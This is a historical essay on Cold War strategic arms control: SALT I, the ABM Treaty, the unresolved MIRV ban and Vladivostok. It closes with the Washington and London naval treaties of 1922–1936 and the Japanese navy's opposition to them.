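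Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, signed both agreements in Moscow on May 26, 1972. The ABM Treaty had no end date. It allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, one protecting the capital and the other a field of ICBMs. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The Soviets kept their system around Moscow, and the Americans chose a missile field in North Dakota but shut down their system there within two years. Because the treaty left both populations undefended, neither country needed ever more missiles to be able to retaliate.

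The other document, the Interim Agreement, was to last five years. Its text, reproduced in FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972), forbade the parties to start building fixed ICBM launchers after July 1, 1972, but gave no numbers for land-based missiles. This freeze left the United States with 1,054 and the Soviet Union with 1,618, counting those under construction. A protocol limited the United States to 710 submarine missiles and the Soviet Union to 950.

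Adding these limits to the land-based totals overstates how many missiles the two countries could have. The United States started from 656 submarine missiles and the Soviet Union from 740, and either could go above its starting level only by retiring an older launcher for each new one. The overall totals would therefore stay at about 1,710 American missiles and 2,358 Soviet ones.

Both countries could modernize their missiles, but they agreed not to convert launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, and not to widen or deepen their silos by more than 10 to 15 percent. The Soviets refused to define a heavy missile, so the Americans issued their own definition, which did not bind the Soviets. The Soviet Union later put the much bigger SS-19 into silos that had held light missiles.

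### What satellites could count

Each party relied on its own satellites and other instruments to check that the other was complying. Both promised not to interfere with each other's instruments and not to hide weapons deliberately. A joint commission would deal with questions about compliance.

The agreement limited launchers because satellites could count them. ICBM silos took a long time to build and stayed in place, so satellites could photograph them. Satellites could also see submarines under construction or in port, provided the docks were not covered, and the American delegation emphasized that the ban on concealment applied there. Mobile ICBMs, carried on trucks or trains, were harder to verify, so the United States wanted to ban them (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). The Soviets would not agree, and the Americans could only declare that deploying them would be inconsistent with the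 agreement's aims. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads.

Satellites did not have to catch every violation. Before the talks, the Pentagon examined what would happen if the Soviets cheated or withdrew under the American proposal of 1968, and concluded that the United States could still destroy Soviet society in retaliation. Both countries had so many missiles that a few dozen hidden launchers would have made little difference, and building enough to matter would have taken years. Cheating or withdrawal was much less dangerous than it would have been in 1946, when a handful of bombs could have decided a war. This made the agreement of 1972 easier to keep than one between equally matched rivals with very few weapons.

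### Why the United States accepted the smaller number

The agreement allowed the Soviet Union about 38 percent more missiles than the United States. The gap was much smaller if bombers, which the agreement did not cover, were counted too. Planners for the next round of talks put the combined totals at about 2,200 for the United States and 2,500 for the Soviet Union, a difference of 14 percent. American missiles were also more accurate, and because some carried several warheads, the United States had more than twice as many warheads. According to the OSD Historical Office, the higher Soviet ceiling was meant to keep the two arsenals roughly equivalent.

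The Americans also had advantages in geography and allies. Their submarines could use bases in Scotland and Spain, and Britain and France had missile submarines of their own. The Soviets said that their larger submarine allowance only partly made up for this, and claimed the right to add more submarines if NATO allies did. The American delegation rejected the argument, so the two governments signed the agreement without settling why its limits were fair.

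Nixon also had a more practical reason to accept an unequal limit. Without one, the numbers would have become more unequal. The Soviet Union was building new launchers, while the United States had none under construction that it could offer to give up. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), prepared to explain the deal, noted that the Soviets were building eight or nine submarines a year and could have 80 to 85 modern ones within five years, with more than 1,000 missiles. The next American submarine could not be ready before 1978 or 1979 even at top speed. The freeze would stop Soviet growth at 62 submarines and require the United States to give up little that it had planned to build.

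### The Jackson amendment and Vladivostok

The Senate approved the ABM Treaty, which set equal limits, by 88 votes to 2. The freeze, which left the Soviets with more missiles, met more opposition. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State who favored strong defenses, thought the American lead in technology would fade while the agreement preserved the Soviet lead in numbers. He had a point, because the agreement did not stop the Soviets from making their missiles more accurate or fitting several warheads to each.

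Congress approved the Interim Agreement that September, but attached an amendment by Jackson asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to levels below the Soviet Union's. The Senate passed the amendment 56 to 35. It did not bind the Soviets, but a later treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, and the administration regarded Jackson as the key figure. Nixon let him choose the general who would represent the Joint Chiefs at the talks.

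American planners therefore sought equal totals of missiles and bombers in the second round, SALT II. They considered setting the total at the American level of 2,200, at the Soviet level of 2,500, or at about 1,500, a large cut. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, doubted that the Soviets would cut to the American level. He thought the Soviet level would be easiest to negotiate, but was not sure that Congress would pay for the extra American weapons. In August 1974 he was still considering a trade in which the Soviets would keep more missiles and bombers in total and the Americans would keep more missiles with multiple warheads. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, dismissed the idea. He was more worried about throw-weight, the total payload a missile force can carry, in which the Soviets had a large advantage.

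President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal numbers at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each country could have 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads. The Soviets dropped their demand to count American aircraft based around their borders. Once both governments had to defend equality at home, they agreed on a total that required little sacrifice from either. It was close to the existing Soviet force and about 200 above the American one.

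Equal numbers of launchers did not end the argument over who was ahead. Schlesinger thought accurate Soviet missiles with heavy payloads could one day destroy most American land-based missiles in their silos. Paul Nitze, who represented the Pentagon at the first talks, thought the Soviet build-up could be aimed at either parity or superiority, according to the chapter *The Nitze Scenario* in the biography *America's Cold Warrior*. Because the Soviet force had been growing throughout, he could not tell from equality in a given year where it would stop.

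President Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II treaty in 1979, but the United States did not ratify it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. Both countries said they would respect its limits anyway. The United States abandoned that commitment in 1986, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew.

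### Parity against the rival explanations

Soviet behavior gives the best evidence that parity mattered. The Soviet Union rejected a freeze when it had a quarter as many missiles as its rival, opened talks when it was catching up, and signed after it had overtaken the United States. *The New Balance in Asia*, a study of relations among the great powers, argues that awareness of parity increased Moscow's interest in the talks. American behavior fits the theory less well, because Washington wanted an agreement even while it was ahead. It proposed limits in 1964, 1967 and 1968 but could not persuade Moscow to accept them.

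The Pentagon's historians nevertheless attribute the Nixon administration's decision to enter the talks to the arrival of strategic parity. They mean parity in vulnerability, which McNamara had conceded in 1967, when the United States still had roughly twice as many missiles as the Soviet Union. That shared vulnerability explains why Washington saw little use in its numerical lead and could consider giving it up. The Soviets needed closer to equal numbers, or at least the prospect of them, because a freeze would make any shortfall permanent.

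Satellites, a rival explanation for the Soviet change of mind, made the agreement possible but were not enough to persuade the Soviets to negotiate. *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, an encyclopedia entry, lists them among three things that had removed earlier obstacles by 1968, along with better relations after the Cuban crisis and the erosion of American superiority. The Soviets had objected to inspections in 1964, and there were none in 1972. But satellites were already in use in 1963, when Khrushchev remarked that both countries could photograph each other from space. In a list of options from January 1964, published by the Office of the Historian, the White House noted that American surveillance might be good enough to check reductions in strategic weapons. The main change by 1967 was that the Americans were willing to rely on it. When the United States offered talks without inspectors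 that March, the Soviets were still far behind and did not reply.

That offer is an imperfect test, because the Vietnam War was also damaging relations at the time. According to another Office of the Historian account, American escalation brought relations close to a standstill for much of 1965 to 1967. But the war cannot be the whole explanation either, because Brezhnev still received Nixon in Moscow in May 1972, two weeks after Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's main port. By then the war was making Washington more eager for a deal. *Diverting the Arms Race*, a Wilson Center working paper, points out that the United States could not afford a faster arms race on top of Vietnam and its other commitments.

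Doubts about missile defense explain the ABM Treaty better than parity does. McNamara argued that offensive missiles were cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them, and that the United States could defeat Soviet defenses by adding decoys or more missiles. Johnson told Kosygin at Glassboro that he was under pressure to spend about $40 billion on ABMs. Two governments can agree to give up an expensive weapon of doubtful value regardless of which is ahead. In 1972 they set equal and permanent limits on defenses, which both had come to see as a poor investment. They froze offensive missiles, on which both still relied, at unequal levels and for only five years.

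Congress pushed Nixon toward an agreement too. In August 1969 the vice president had to break a tie in the Senate to save Nixon's ABM program. Nixon could not be sure that the program would survive long enough to bargain with, let alone that Congress would pay for a new missile race. Time's *The Detente Dilemma* notes that conservatives who talked of regaining superiority soon recoiled from the cost and the technical obstacles. But the threat to build ABMs had probably helped start the talks, since Gromyko made his offer just after an earlier Senate vote to go ahead with them. The program was useful in negotiations as long as the Soviets thought it might be built and the Americans were willing to give most of it up.

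Improved relations between the United States and China gave Moscow another motive to reach an agreement. The Soviet Union and China had fought on their border in 1969, and Nixon visited Beijing three months before he went to Moscow. However, the two superpowers had settled the outline of the deal in May 1971, two months before Nixon announced his visit to China. The improved relations may have encouraged Brezhnev to finish the agreement and hold a successful summit, but they cannot explain why he entered the talks or agreed to the basic trade.

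None of these causes explains why Moscow twice refused limits based on the existing balance, then accepted a freeze once the balance had shifted in its favor. Parity probably determined what kind of limit the Soviets could accept, while the other causes affected when the two governments agreed and which weapons the agreements covered.

### Did Washington ever accept parity?

Historians disagree about whether the agreements were a form of restraint. Cameron's *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) contrasts an older view of arms control as cooperation to make nuclear war less likely with newer work that treats it as a form of competition. Cameron lists Raymond Garthoff's *Détente and Confrontation* among the older scholarship. Garthoff, who served on the American SALT delegation, treats parity as central. He argues that Soviet leaders saw détente as a way to help the United States adjust from superiority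 to a more modest role, so they attached great importance to American recognition of their equality.

Brendan Green and John Maurer think Washington never settled for equality. They and Cameron think the United States used the talks to restrain Soviet advantages, such as sheer numbers, while keeping its own lead in advanced technology free of limits. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) warns against taking negotiations as proof that rivals have become more cooperative, and argues that supporters of the ABM Treaty pursued disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time. NPEC's *Making Arms Control Competitive Again* summarizes the advice he has since drawn from this history, which is that the United States should not limit technologies in which it has a decisive lead and should insist on equal limits in others.

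According to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), Cameron's earlier book *The Double Game* follows three presidents who struggled to reconcile their private convictions about the arms race with what the public wanted. For Nixon, this meant negotiating parity while hoping to escape it. The Wilson Center working paper says he and Kissinger gambled that missiles with multiple warheads would restore American superiority, but misjudged how quickly the Soviets would follow.

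The documents from the Johnson years support much of this. In 1968 the Joint Chiefs said any agreement had to preserve overall American superiority in numbers and leave the United States free to modernize. The proposal approved that August did not explicitly require numerical superiority, but it did not limit multiple warheads, and officials agreed to continue testing them on schedule. The agreements of 1972 also did not limit the technology in which the United States was furthest ahead.

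It is less clear that Nixon was carrying out a coherent competitive strategy. Arms Control Wonk's *Nixon, Kissinger, and SALT* (2012), based on about 1,000 pages of American records, finds that he had an uncertain grasp of the issues and left much to Kissinger. The Nitze biography's chapter *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975* says the two men wanted a deal to improve relations with Moscow and cared little about its details. Some officials were plainly trying to gain an advantage, but others may have accepted gaps in the agreement because closing them would have delayed the summit.

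Maurer and Green explain well what the United States left out of the agreements, and their account is consistent with the evidence that the Soviets would freeze their forces only once they had caught up. But it changes the lesson for other rivals. If Washington accepted equality in missiles because it expected to stay ahead in warheads and accuracy, then parity in missiles helped partly because the two sides were unequal in other respects. Rivals who were equal in every respect would have no such advantage and might find a freeze harder to accept.

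## The ban on multiple warheads that was not agreed

The 1972 agreements did not limit MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let one missile carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The United States already had MIRVs and the Soviet Union did not. Two years earlier, each government had offered to ban them on terms the other would not accept. This failure is as close as this history comes to a controlled comparison, because the same two states were negotiating over missiles and MIRVs in the same talks, and they were roughly level in missiles while the United States was years ahead in MIRVs. The comparison is imperfect because satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile.

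### Why MIRVs favor striking first

The first long-range missiles carried one warhead, and some later ones scattered two or three around a single target. A missile with MIRVs has a small maneuvering stage that releases its warheads one after another, each on its own course. Kieninger (2016) explains in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* that with MIRVs, the United States could cheaply double or triple the number of warheads on its existing missiles. MIRVs could also overwhelm a missile defense, which has to intercept every warhead.

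Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all 100 destroys 50 silos and has no missiles left, while its victim still has 50. If every missile carries three warheads, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 67 missiles and keep the other 33, which carry 99 warheads, in reserve. The countries start equal in both cases, but in the second case each has a strong reason to fire first in a crisis.

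Missile submarines weaken this reasoning, because an attacker can't destroy submarines it can't find. Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet delegate, made this point at the talks in April 1970, according to *The "Launch on Warning" Question in the First Phase of SALT* (1973), a declassified paper. He added that a country with early-warning systems might launch its missiles before an attacker's warheads reached the silos. But a government that plans to launch on warning has only minutes to decide whether the warning is real.

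### A head start of five years

President Johnson authorized the American MIRV program in January 1965 as a precaution against Soviet missile defenses. The United States first tested the system in flight in August 1968 and began deploying it in 1970. The Soviet Union began testing its own MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974.

Before the first test, Robert McNamara and the State Department opposed the American MIRV program because they expected it to make the Soviets develop MIRVs too. In January 1967 the department's experts proposed a ban on testing any new kind of weapon, which would have covered MIRVs without naming them. Neither country had yet tested one, so the ban would have treated both alike.

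Johnson and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, seemed willing to support a MIRV ban in 1968, but they kept it out of the American negotiating proposal to avoid a fight with the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Raymond Garthoff thinks they would have proposed a complete ban on MIRVs and missile defenses if the invasion of Czechoslovakia had not stopped the talks from opening.

Gerard Smith, who led the delegation under President Nixon, tried again in 1969 with a plan called "Stop Where We Are". The Soviet Union would stop adding land-based missiles, the United States would stop its MIRV program, and both would give up missile defenses. Smith thought a halt to MIRV testing was the only thing the Soviets might accept as a fair exchange for halting their build-up.

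Smith's agency also predicted that the American lead would not last. It estimated that by 1978 the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile, could carry up to eight warheads. Four hundred SS-9s could then aim 3,200 accurate warheads at about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based force.

There was little time to act on this warning. The United States had tested MIRVs on Minuteman missiles seven times by June 1969 and had scheduled 21 more tests for the following year. Nixon forbade Smith to present his plan. He also barred the delegation from asking for Soviet views on MIRVs when exploratory talks opened in Helsinki that November. The Soviets did not raise the subject either.

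### What each side offered in April 1970

Congress was less willing to wait. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling for an immediate halt to the deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons. Nixon had meanwhile ordered officials, in *National Security Decision Memorandum 49* (1970), to prepare four possible negotiating positions, of which only one included a ban on MIRVs. When the talks moved to Vienna that month, the two governments made these offers:

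| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight testing | banned | allowed |
| Production | allowed | banned |
| Deployment | banned | banned |
| On-site inspection | required | none |

The United States had nearly finished testing MIRVs. Its proposal would have let it keep making and storing them, while the Soviet Union could not have found out whether its own worked. If the agreement had collapsed, the United States could have started fitting MIRVs to its missiles immediately, but the Soviet Union would have needed years of tests.

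The Soviet proposal would have stopped American production while Soviet engineers used flight tests to catch up. Both countries would eventually have had a proven design and, if neither cheated, no stock of finished weapons. But the United States could not have checked for cheating without inspectors, because factories make warheads indoors.

A ban on all three activities would have closed both loopholes. Once the United States had completed its tests in the summer of 1970, the Soviets would consider only such a ban. Even under that ban, the Americans would have kept a design they knew worked.

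### Were the offers serious?

Kieninger argues that the White House designed its offer to satisfy Congress and fail in Vienna. Nixon had told Kissinger the previous October that MIRVs were the only issue "we really want to hold the line on". Both men knew that the Soviets rejected inspectors. John McCloy, who chaired the president's advisory committee on arms control, complained to Nixon in June 1970 that the demand for inspections let others accuse the United States of making an unreasonable proposal.

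The administration blamed the Soviets. The *Special SALT Brief* (1972), written to explain the final agreements, noted that the United States had tried to limit testing and deployment because these were the easiest to verify, while the Soviets wanted to limit production without allowing the necessary inspections. This criticism of the Soviet offer is fair, but it does not explain why the United States left production out of its own proposal, especially since it was asking for inspectors anyway.

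It is harder to judge whether the Soviets would have accepted a better offer, because the Americans never made one. By June 1969 the CIA had detected the first signs of a Soviet MIRV program. Time's *SALT*, a report from before the talks, predicted that the Soviets would delay serious bargaining until they had caught up. If that prediction was right, Smith's plan might have failed too, even though it would have halted the American program while the Soviets were still behind.

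### Whether anyone could have checked a ban

Satellites and radar could observe flight tests, so a test ban agreed before either country had a working MIRV would not have needed inspectors. The State Department, Smith's agency, McCloy's committee and Kissinger's scientific advisers thought American intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors. The Joint Chiefs disagreed, objecting that a testing moratorium would mean trusting an unpredictable adversary.

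Their concern had some basis. A test ban would have had to cover every kind of multiple or maneuvering warhead. Otherwise, a country could have developed MIRVs while claiming to test something simpler. *The Technological Consequences of a MIRV Flight Ban*, a 1969 government study that Frank Perez of the State Department sent to Kissinger, examined possible ways around a ban.

Pentagon witnesses went further and suggested that the Soviets might already have most of what they needed for MIRVs. The SS-9 had flown with three warheads. According to the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, the Pentagon official John Foster told Congress in 1969 that the Soviets might deploy this payload without any more flight tests. In 1972 Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, called the question of whether the three warheads could be aimed separately "semantics". But warheads only count as MIRVs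 if they can be aimed separately. By blurring this distinction, the witnesses made the American lead look smaller and a test ban look less useful.

After the United States finished testing MIRVs, verification became a much more serious problem. Potter (1977) describes the common view that inspectors would need to examine a missile at close range with a radiation detector to know whether it still carried MIRVs. Supporters and critics of the earlier American position therefore tended to agree that a later ban was unlikely.

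The American lead made verification harder in another way. Satellites could verify only a ban on testing, and by 1970 such a ban would have restricted the Soviet Union far more than the United States. The Soviets wanted to ban production instead, which would have been fairer to them but impossible to verify without inspectors.

### The generals and the White House

Military pressure mattered most under Johnson, who needed the Joint Chiefs' support for any proposal. Nixon and Kissinger wanted MIRVs themselves, but a president who wanted a ban would have had allies in his own government. Laird accepted in June 1969 that a ban was in the American interest, though he had reversed his position by September, and two members of Kissinger's staff favored Smith's plan.

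Nixon regretted losing the ten-to-one advantage he thought the United States had held during the Cuban missile crisis. He could no longer hope for superiority in numbers, so he wanted at least to stay ahead in quality. In June 1972 Kissinger told senators he was confident the United States would keep its lead in warheads for the five years of the missile freeze, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs.

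This is the strongest explanation for the American position, but countries do sometimes trade away a lead, as the United States did in missile defense. By then Washington had come to see missile defense as a poor investment that it could do without, whereas MIRVs were cheap and worked.

The main public argument for MIRVs had been that they could get through Soviet defenses. That argument lost most of its force once the ABM Treaty capped those defenses at a low level, but the United States kept deploying MIRVs, evidently because the White House valued its lead in MIRVs for its own sake. Arms Control Wonk (2016) observes that MIRVs were enough to keep the arms race going at full speed without a race in missile defenses.

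### What happened to the lead

In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, assured Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the agreement was safe. Haig calculated that the missiles it permitted would carry about 5,900 American warheads and 3,700 Soviet ones. The Soviet figure assumed that the Soviet Union did not deploy MIRVs.

The Soviets began to do so two years later. Their missiles were generally larger than American ones, so they could carry more warheads. The Soviet Union was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force, and some intelligence projections for the mid-1980s were as high as 14,000 in total. Later Western estimates are about 6,400 for 1985, when American land-based missiles carried a little over 2,100.

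Many American officials feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of the Minuteman force. They probably overestimated the danger. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), which Kieninger cites, uses Soviet evidence to argue that the USSR's missiles were less accurate than American intelligence had believed. But the fear still shaped policy. American missile submarines could only partly reduce it, because they could retaliate after an attack but could not make the land-based missiles less tempting targets.

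By early 1973, Kissinger had warned a colleague that equal numbers of MIRVs would not help the United States, because they would recreate "a first strike world". In an April memorandum, Kissinger (1973) gave Nixon three options. The first was a total freeze, under which the Soviets would get no MIRVs and the United States would stop adding them and give up Trident, its planned missile submarine. The second would have banned MIRVs on heavy missiles and allowed equal numbers on light ones. The third would have kept the Soviets from putting MIRVs on land-based missiles while leaving the American advantage and Trident intact.

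The proposal Kissinger took to Brezhnev in May was close to the third. The Soviets would refrain from testing MIRVs on land-based missiles until the interim agreement expired, while the United States kept the MIRVs it had. Brezhnev refused. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In March 1974 he offered the Soviets a larger total force in return for fewer MIRVs, but Brezhnev insisted on equality in MIRVs too.

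The Soviets won that equality at Vladivostok in November, although they had only just begun deploying MIRVs. The two governments agreed on a limit once both had the weapon, which fits the view that parity helps. But by then neither would give up MIRVs, and the ceiling of 1,320 missiles each left room for thousands more warheads.

### Kissinger's regret

At a press briefing on December 3, 1974, Kissinger said he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) calls this the closest he came to second-guessing his record in arms control.

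Many people had thought through the implications of MIRVs on Kissinger's behalf. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kissinger the Revisionist*, the Senate had urged the negotiators to deal with MIRVs in time, but Kissinger resented the advice and ignored it. His own staff had also sent him the forecast of 3,200 Soviet warheads in a June 1969 memorandum. His mistake was more in believing that the United States could stay far enough ahead for Soviet MIRVs not to matter than in failing to foresee them.

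### The lead that parity concealed

The superpowers were near parity by most overall measures in 1972, which made a freeze on missiles possible. Parity also made MIRVs more valuable to Nixon, because they were one of the few areas in which the United States could still be clearly ahead. Smith had warned him in 1969 that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Rivals that look equal overall may agree to limit older weapons but leave out the newest, in which one of them expects to lead.

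The best time for a ban was probably before August 1968, when neither country had tested a MIRV and both would have given up the same thing. But the United States was already preparing its tests, and formal talks did not begin until 15 months after that date. The Stimson Center's *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* now urges China, India and Pakistan to proceed slowly and limit how many of their missiles carry multiple warheads.

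## The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936: restraint at agreed unequal levels

In February 1922, Japan agreed to keep a smaller battle fleet than Britain or the United States, fifty years before the United States accepted a freeze that left the Soviet Union with more missiles. The three countries signed the Washington Treaty along with France and Italy. Its limits lapsed at the end of 1936, after Japan demanded equality and the British and Americans refused.

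### An offer to scrap ships

After the First World War, Britain, Japan and the United States were all planning larger capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers). Japan wanted an "eight-eight fleet" of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers. The United States had decided on a "Navy Second to None" and put half of it in the Pacific (Costlow 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*).

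On November 12, 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the American, British and Japanese navies stop building capital ships for ten years and scrap many of those they had. Associated Press' *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921) put the total to be scrapped at 66 ships and almost 1.88 million tons. The United States offered to give up the most. It would scrap 15 old capital ships and 15 unfinished ones on which it had already spent more than $330 million (Harding and Hughes, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1921).

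The treaty kept most of this plan. For each country, the table shows the tonnage Hughes wanted it to scrap or cancel, the capital ships it could keep at first under the treaty, and the ceiling on their replacements.

| | Tons to scrap, 1921 proposal | Capital ships kept | Ceiling in tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 845,740 | 18 | 525,000 |
| Britain | 583,375 | 22 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 448,928 | 10 | 315,000 |
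| France | none proposed | 10 | 175,000 |
| Italy | none proposed | 10 | 175,000 |

Japan's ceiling was therefore 60 percent of the British and American ones. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship on Hughes's list of ships to scrap. In return, the United States could finish two ships more than 90 percent complete, and Britain could build two new ones (Naval Gazing, 2018).

The treaty gave the three countries six months from its entry into force to disable the ships they were giving up and 18 months to finish scrapping them (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922, in Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States). Because they disarmed at the same time, none had to trust the others to follow later, as the Soviet Union would have had to under the Baruch Plan. The treaty provided for no inspectors. Each government only had to tell the others when it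 started and finished a replacement ship, and how big it was. These reports were enough for battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could watch.

### Why Japan accepted 60 percent

The Japanese navy had believed since 1907 that it needed 70 percent of American strength. According to the historian Sadao Asada, writing in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), Japanese planners assumed that an attacking fleet crossing the Pacific would need to be at least 50 percent larger than the defending fleet. The American fleet would be only 43 percent larger if Japan had 70 percent of its strength, but 67 percent larger if Japan had 60 percent. Japanese intelligence reports suggested that American planners also thought they needed a three-to-two advantage. If so, a ratio that made Japan safe from attack would also stop the United States from fighting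 its way to the Philippines, which it then ruled.

Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and head of the Japanese delegation, accepted 60 percent because he thought Japan would do worse in a race. In 1919 he had told a parliamentary committee that Japan was "simply not up to" competing with the United States. Japan would indeed have had only about 53 percent of American tonnage if both countries had kept the modern ships in Hughes's plan and finished those they had started building or assembled materials for. Japan planned eight more ships, but Kato doubted it could pay for them. The navy already took up nearly a third of the government's budget, and the country was in a recession. According to a commentary, Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922), reducing the competition might save Japan from ruin.

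An unequal ceiling thus appealed to the weaker side because the United States could build more ships. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* lists the cut to the American fleet as part of the treaty's appeal to Kato. The United States might not have used its greater capacity, since Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships. But the unfinished ships were still useful in bargaining, as missile defense would be half a century later.

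Kato's chief naval adviser, Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, who was no relation, drew the opposite conclusion from American industrial strength. He argued that the United States could keep a small navy in peacetime because its factories could turn to building warships once a war began. Japan could not expand its fleet that way, he thought, so it needed a large one from the start. He believed Japan was entitled to full equality and that 70 percent was already a concession. The two men agreed about the gap in industrial strength, but the minister was thinking about how a peacetime building race would end, and the adviser about how a war would go.

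A ban on new fortifications made the lower ratio easier for Japan to accept. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build or strengthen naval bases in most of their Pacific island territories, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong but not Hawaii or Singapore. Kato Tomosaburo thought American bases near Japan mattered more than a few points in the ratio. A fleet that had to fight thousands of miles from a well-equipped base would lose part of its advantage in numbers. The ban therefore gave Japan some of the security it had sought from a higher ratio.

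The Americans also knew how far Japan would compromise, because a small code-breaking bureau under Herbert Yardley was reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams. According to *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a National Security Agency (NSA) history, Tokyo told the delegates on November 28 to avoid a clash with the United States and allowed them to accept 60 percent if pressed. The bureau had decoded the message by December 2. Hughes kept pressing, and the Japanese accepted about a week later.

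Yardley considered this his bureau's most important telegram, but it may not have changed the result much. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) calls the decoded messages "of mixed importance" because some arrived late and repeated what newspapers had already printed. It does credit them with helping to bring Japan down to the lowest ratio it would accept. According to Asada, Kato Tomosaburo decided as soon as he heard Hughes's proposal that Japan had to accept it. The telegrams probably kept Hughes from offering a compromise of 65 or 70 percent, but Kato was already willing to settle because of Japan's weakness.

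### The race in cruisers

Hughes had also proposed limits on the total tonnage of smaller warships. Britain and the United States would each have had 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons of submarines, with Japan again at 60 percent. This part of the plan failed because France, unhappy with its small share of battleships, refused to accept tight limits on submarines. Britain then refused to limit the ships it would need to hunt submarines.

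The treaty set a total limit on aircraft carriers, at the same ratio of five to three. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but a country could build as many cruisers as it liked. Navies soon treated the maximum as the standard design, and the building race that the treaty had stopped in battleships continued in cruisers. Foreign observers could count cruisers but could not verify their tonnage, and several of Japan's were well above 10,000 tons.

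Japan had a particular reason to build the types of ship the treaty did not limit. Its planners now expected large submarines to wear down the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific, so that Japan's own battleships would meet a weaker enemy. Carriers offered another way to compensate. The treaty let each country convert two hulls into carriers instead of scrapping them, and Japan used the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which were both on Hughes's original list and later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

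In 1927 Britain, Japan and the United States met in Geneva to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The talks collapsed after six weeks because Britain and the United States could not agree on what equality in cruisers meant. They had accepted equality in battleships and were willing to accept it in cruisers, but Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones that could operate across the Pacific. Japan's demand for 70 percent might have wrecked the talks if Britain and the United States had not disagreed first.

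The three countries tried again in London in 1930. They extended the halt in battleship building through 1936, as NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* records, and set the following limits on smaller warships, in tons:

| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
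| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The British and Americans settled their dispute by letting each have more of the type of cruiser it preferred. Japan's total was just under 70 percent of the American total. Its limit for heavy cruisers was only 60 percent, but the United States agreed to delay building its last three, which kept the actual ratio higher for several years. France and Italy did not accept these limits because Italy demanded equality with France and France refused.

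Japan got parity in submarines but was still dissatisfied, because the agreed limit was lower than it wanted. It had asked for about 78,000 tons, roughly what it already had. Its plan for wearing down the American fleet required a certain number of submarines regardless of how many the United States had, so accepting the lower limit meant giving up part of that plan.

### The revolt in the Japanese navy

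Opposition had begun on the day Japan accepted 60 percent in 1921, when Kato Kanji, in tears, shouted that "war with America starts now". Kato Tomosaburo had overruled him and sent his own messages to Tokyo to get the government's approval. Kato Tomosaburo also wanted to let civilians serve as navy minister and to give the minister firm control over the Naval General Staff, which planned for war, but he died in August 1923 before he could make either change.

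By then Kato Kanji was the staff's deputy chief. In February 1923 the government approved a new national defense policy that followed his view that a clash with the United States was inevitable. It listed American economic policy in China and discrimination against Japanese immigrants among the causes. The treaty's practical consequences also angered officers. The naval academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth as large as the one before. Those who remained in the navy trained harder to make up for the missing ships, and in August 1927 four cruisers collided during a night exercise, causing 120 casualties.

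In 1930 Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the London Treaty over the objections of Kato Kanji, who was now chief of the Naval General Staff. Kato and his supporters claimed that the government had no right to set the size of the fleet without the staff's consent, since the emperor commanded the armed forces. A nationalist shot Hamaguchi that November, and he died the following year. In September 1931 the Japanese army began seizing Manchuria, in northeastern China, without the cabinet's approval. In May 1932 young naval officers helped murder another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi. Asada notes that three of the conspirators came from the academy classes affected by the cuts.

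*Return to great power competition*, a study of the Japanese navy's public relations, finds that the navy lost control of the public debate after the London conference and the seizure of Manchuria, and tried to regain control from mid-1933. Over about the next year, the navy minister, Osumi Mineo, forced many supporters of the treaties to retire. A review published by The Japan Society describes how the Naval General Staff, which wanted a large fleet, gained influence over the ministry officials who wanted to honor the treaties.

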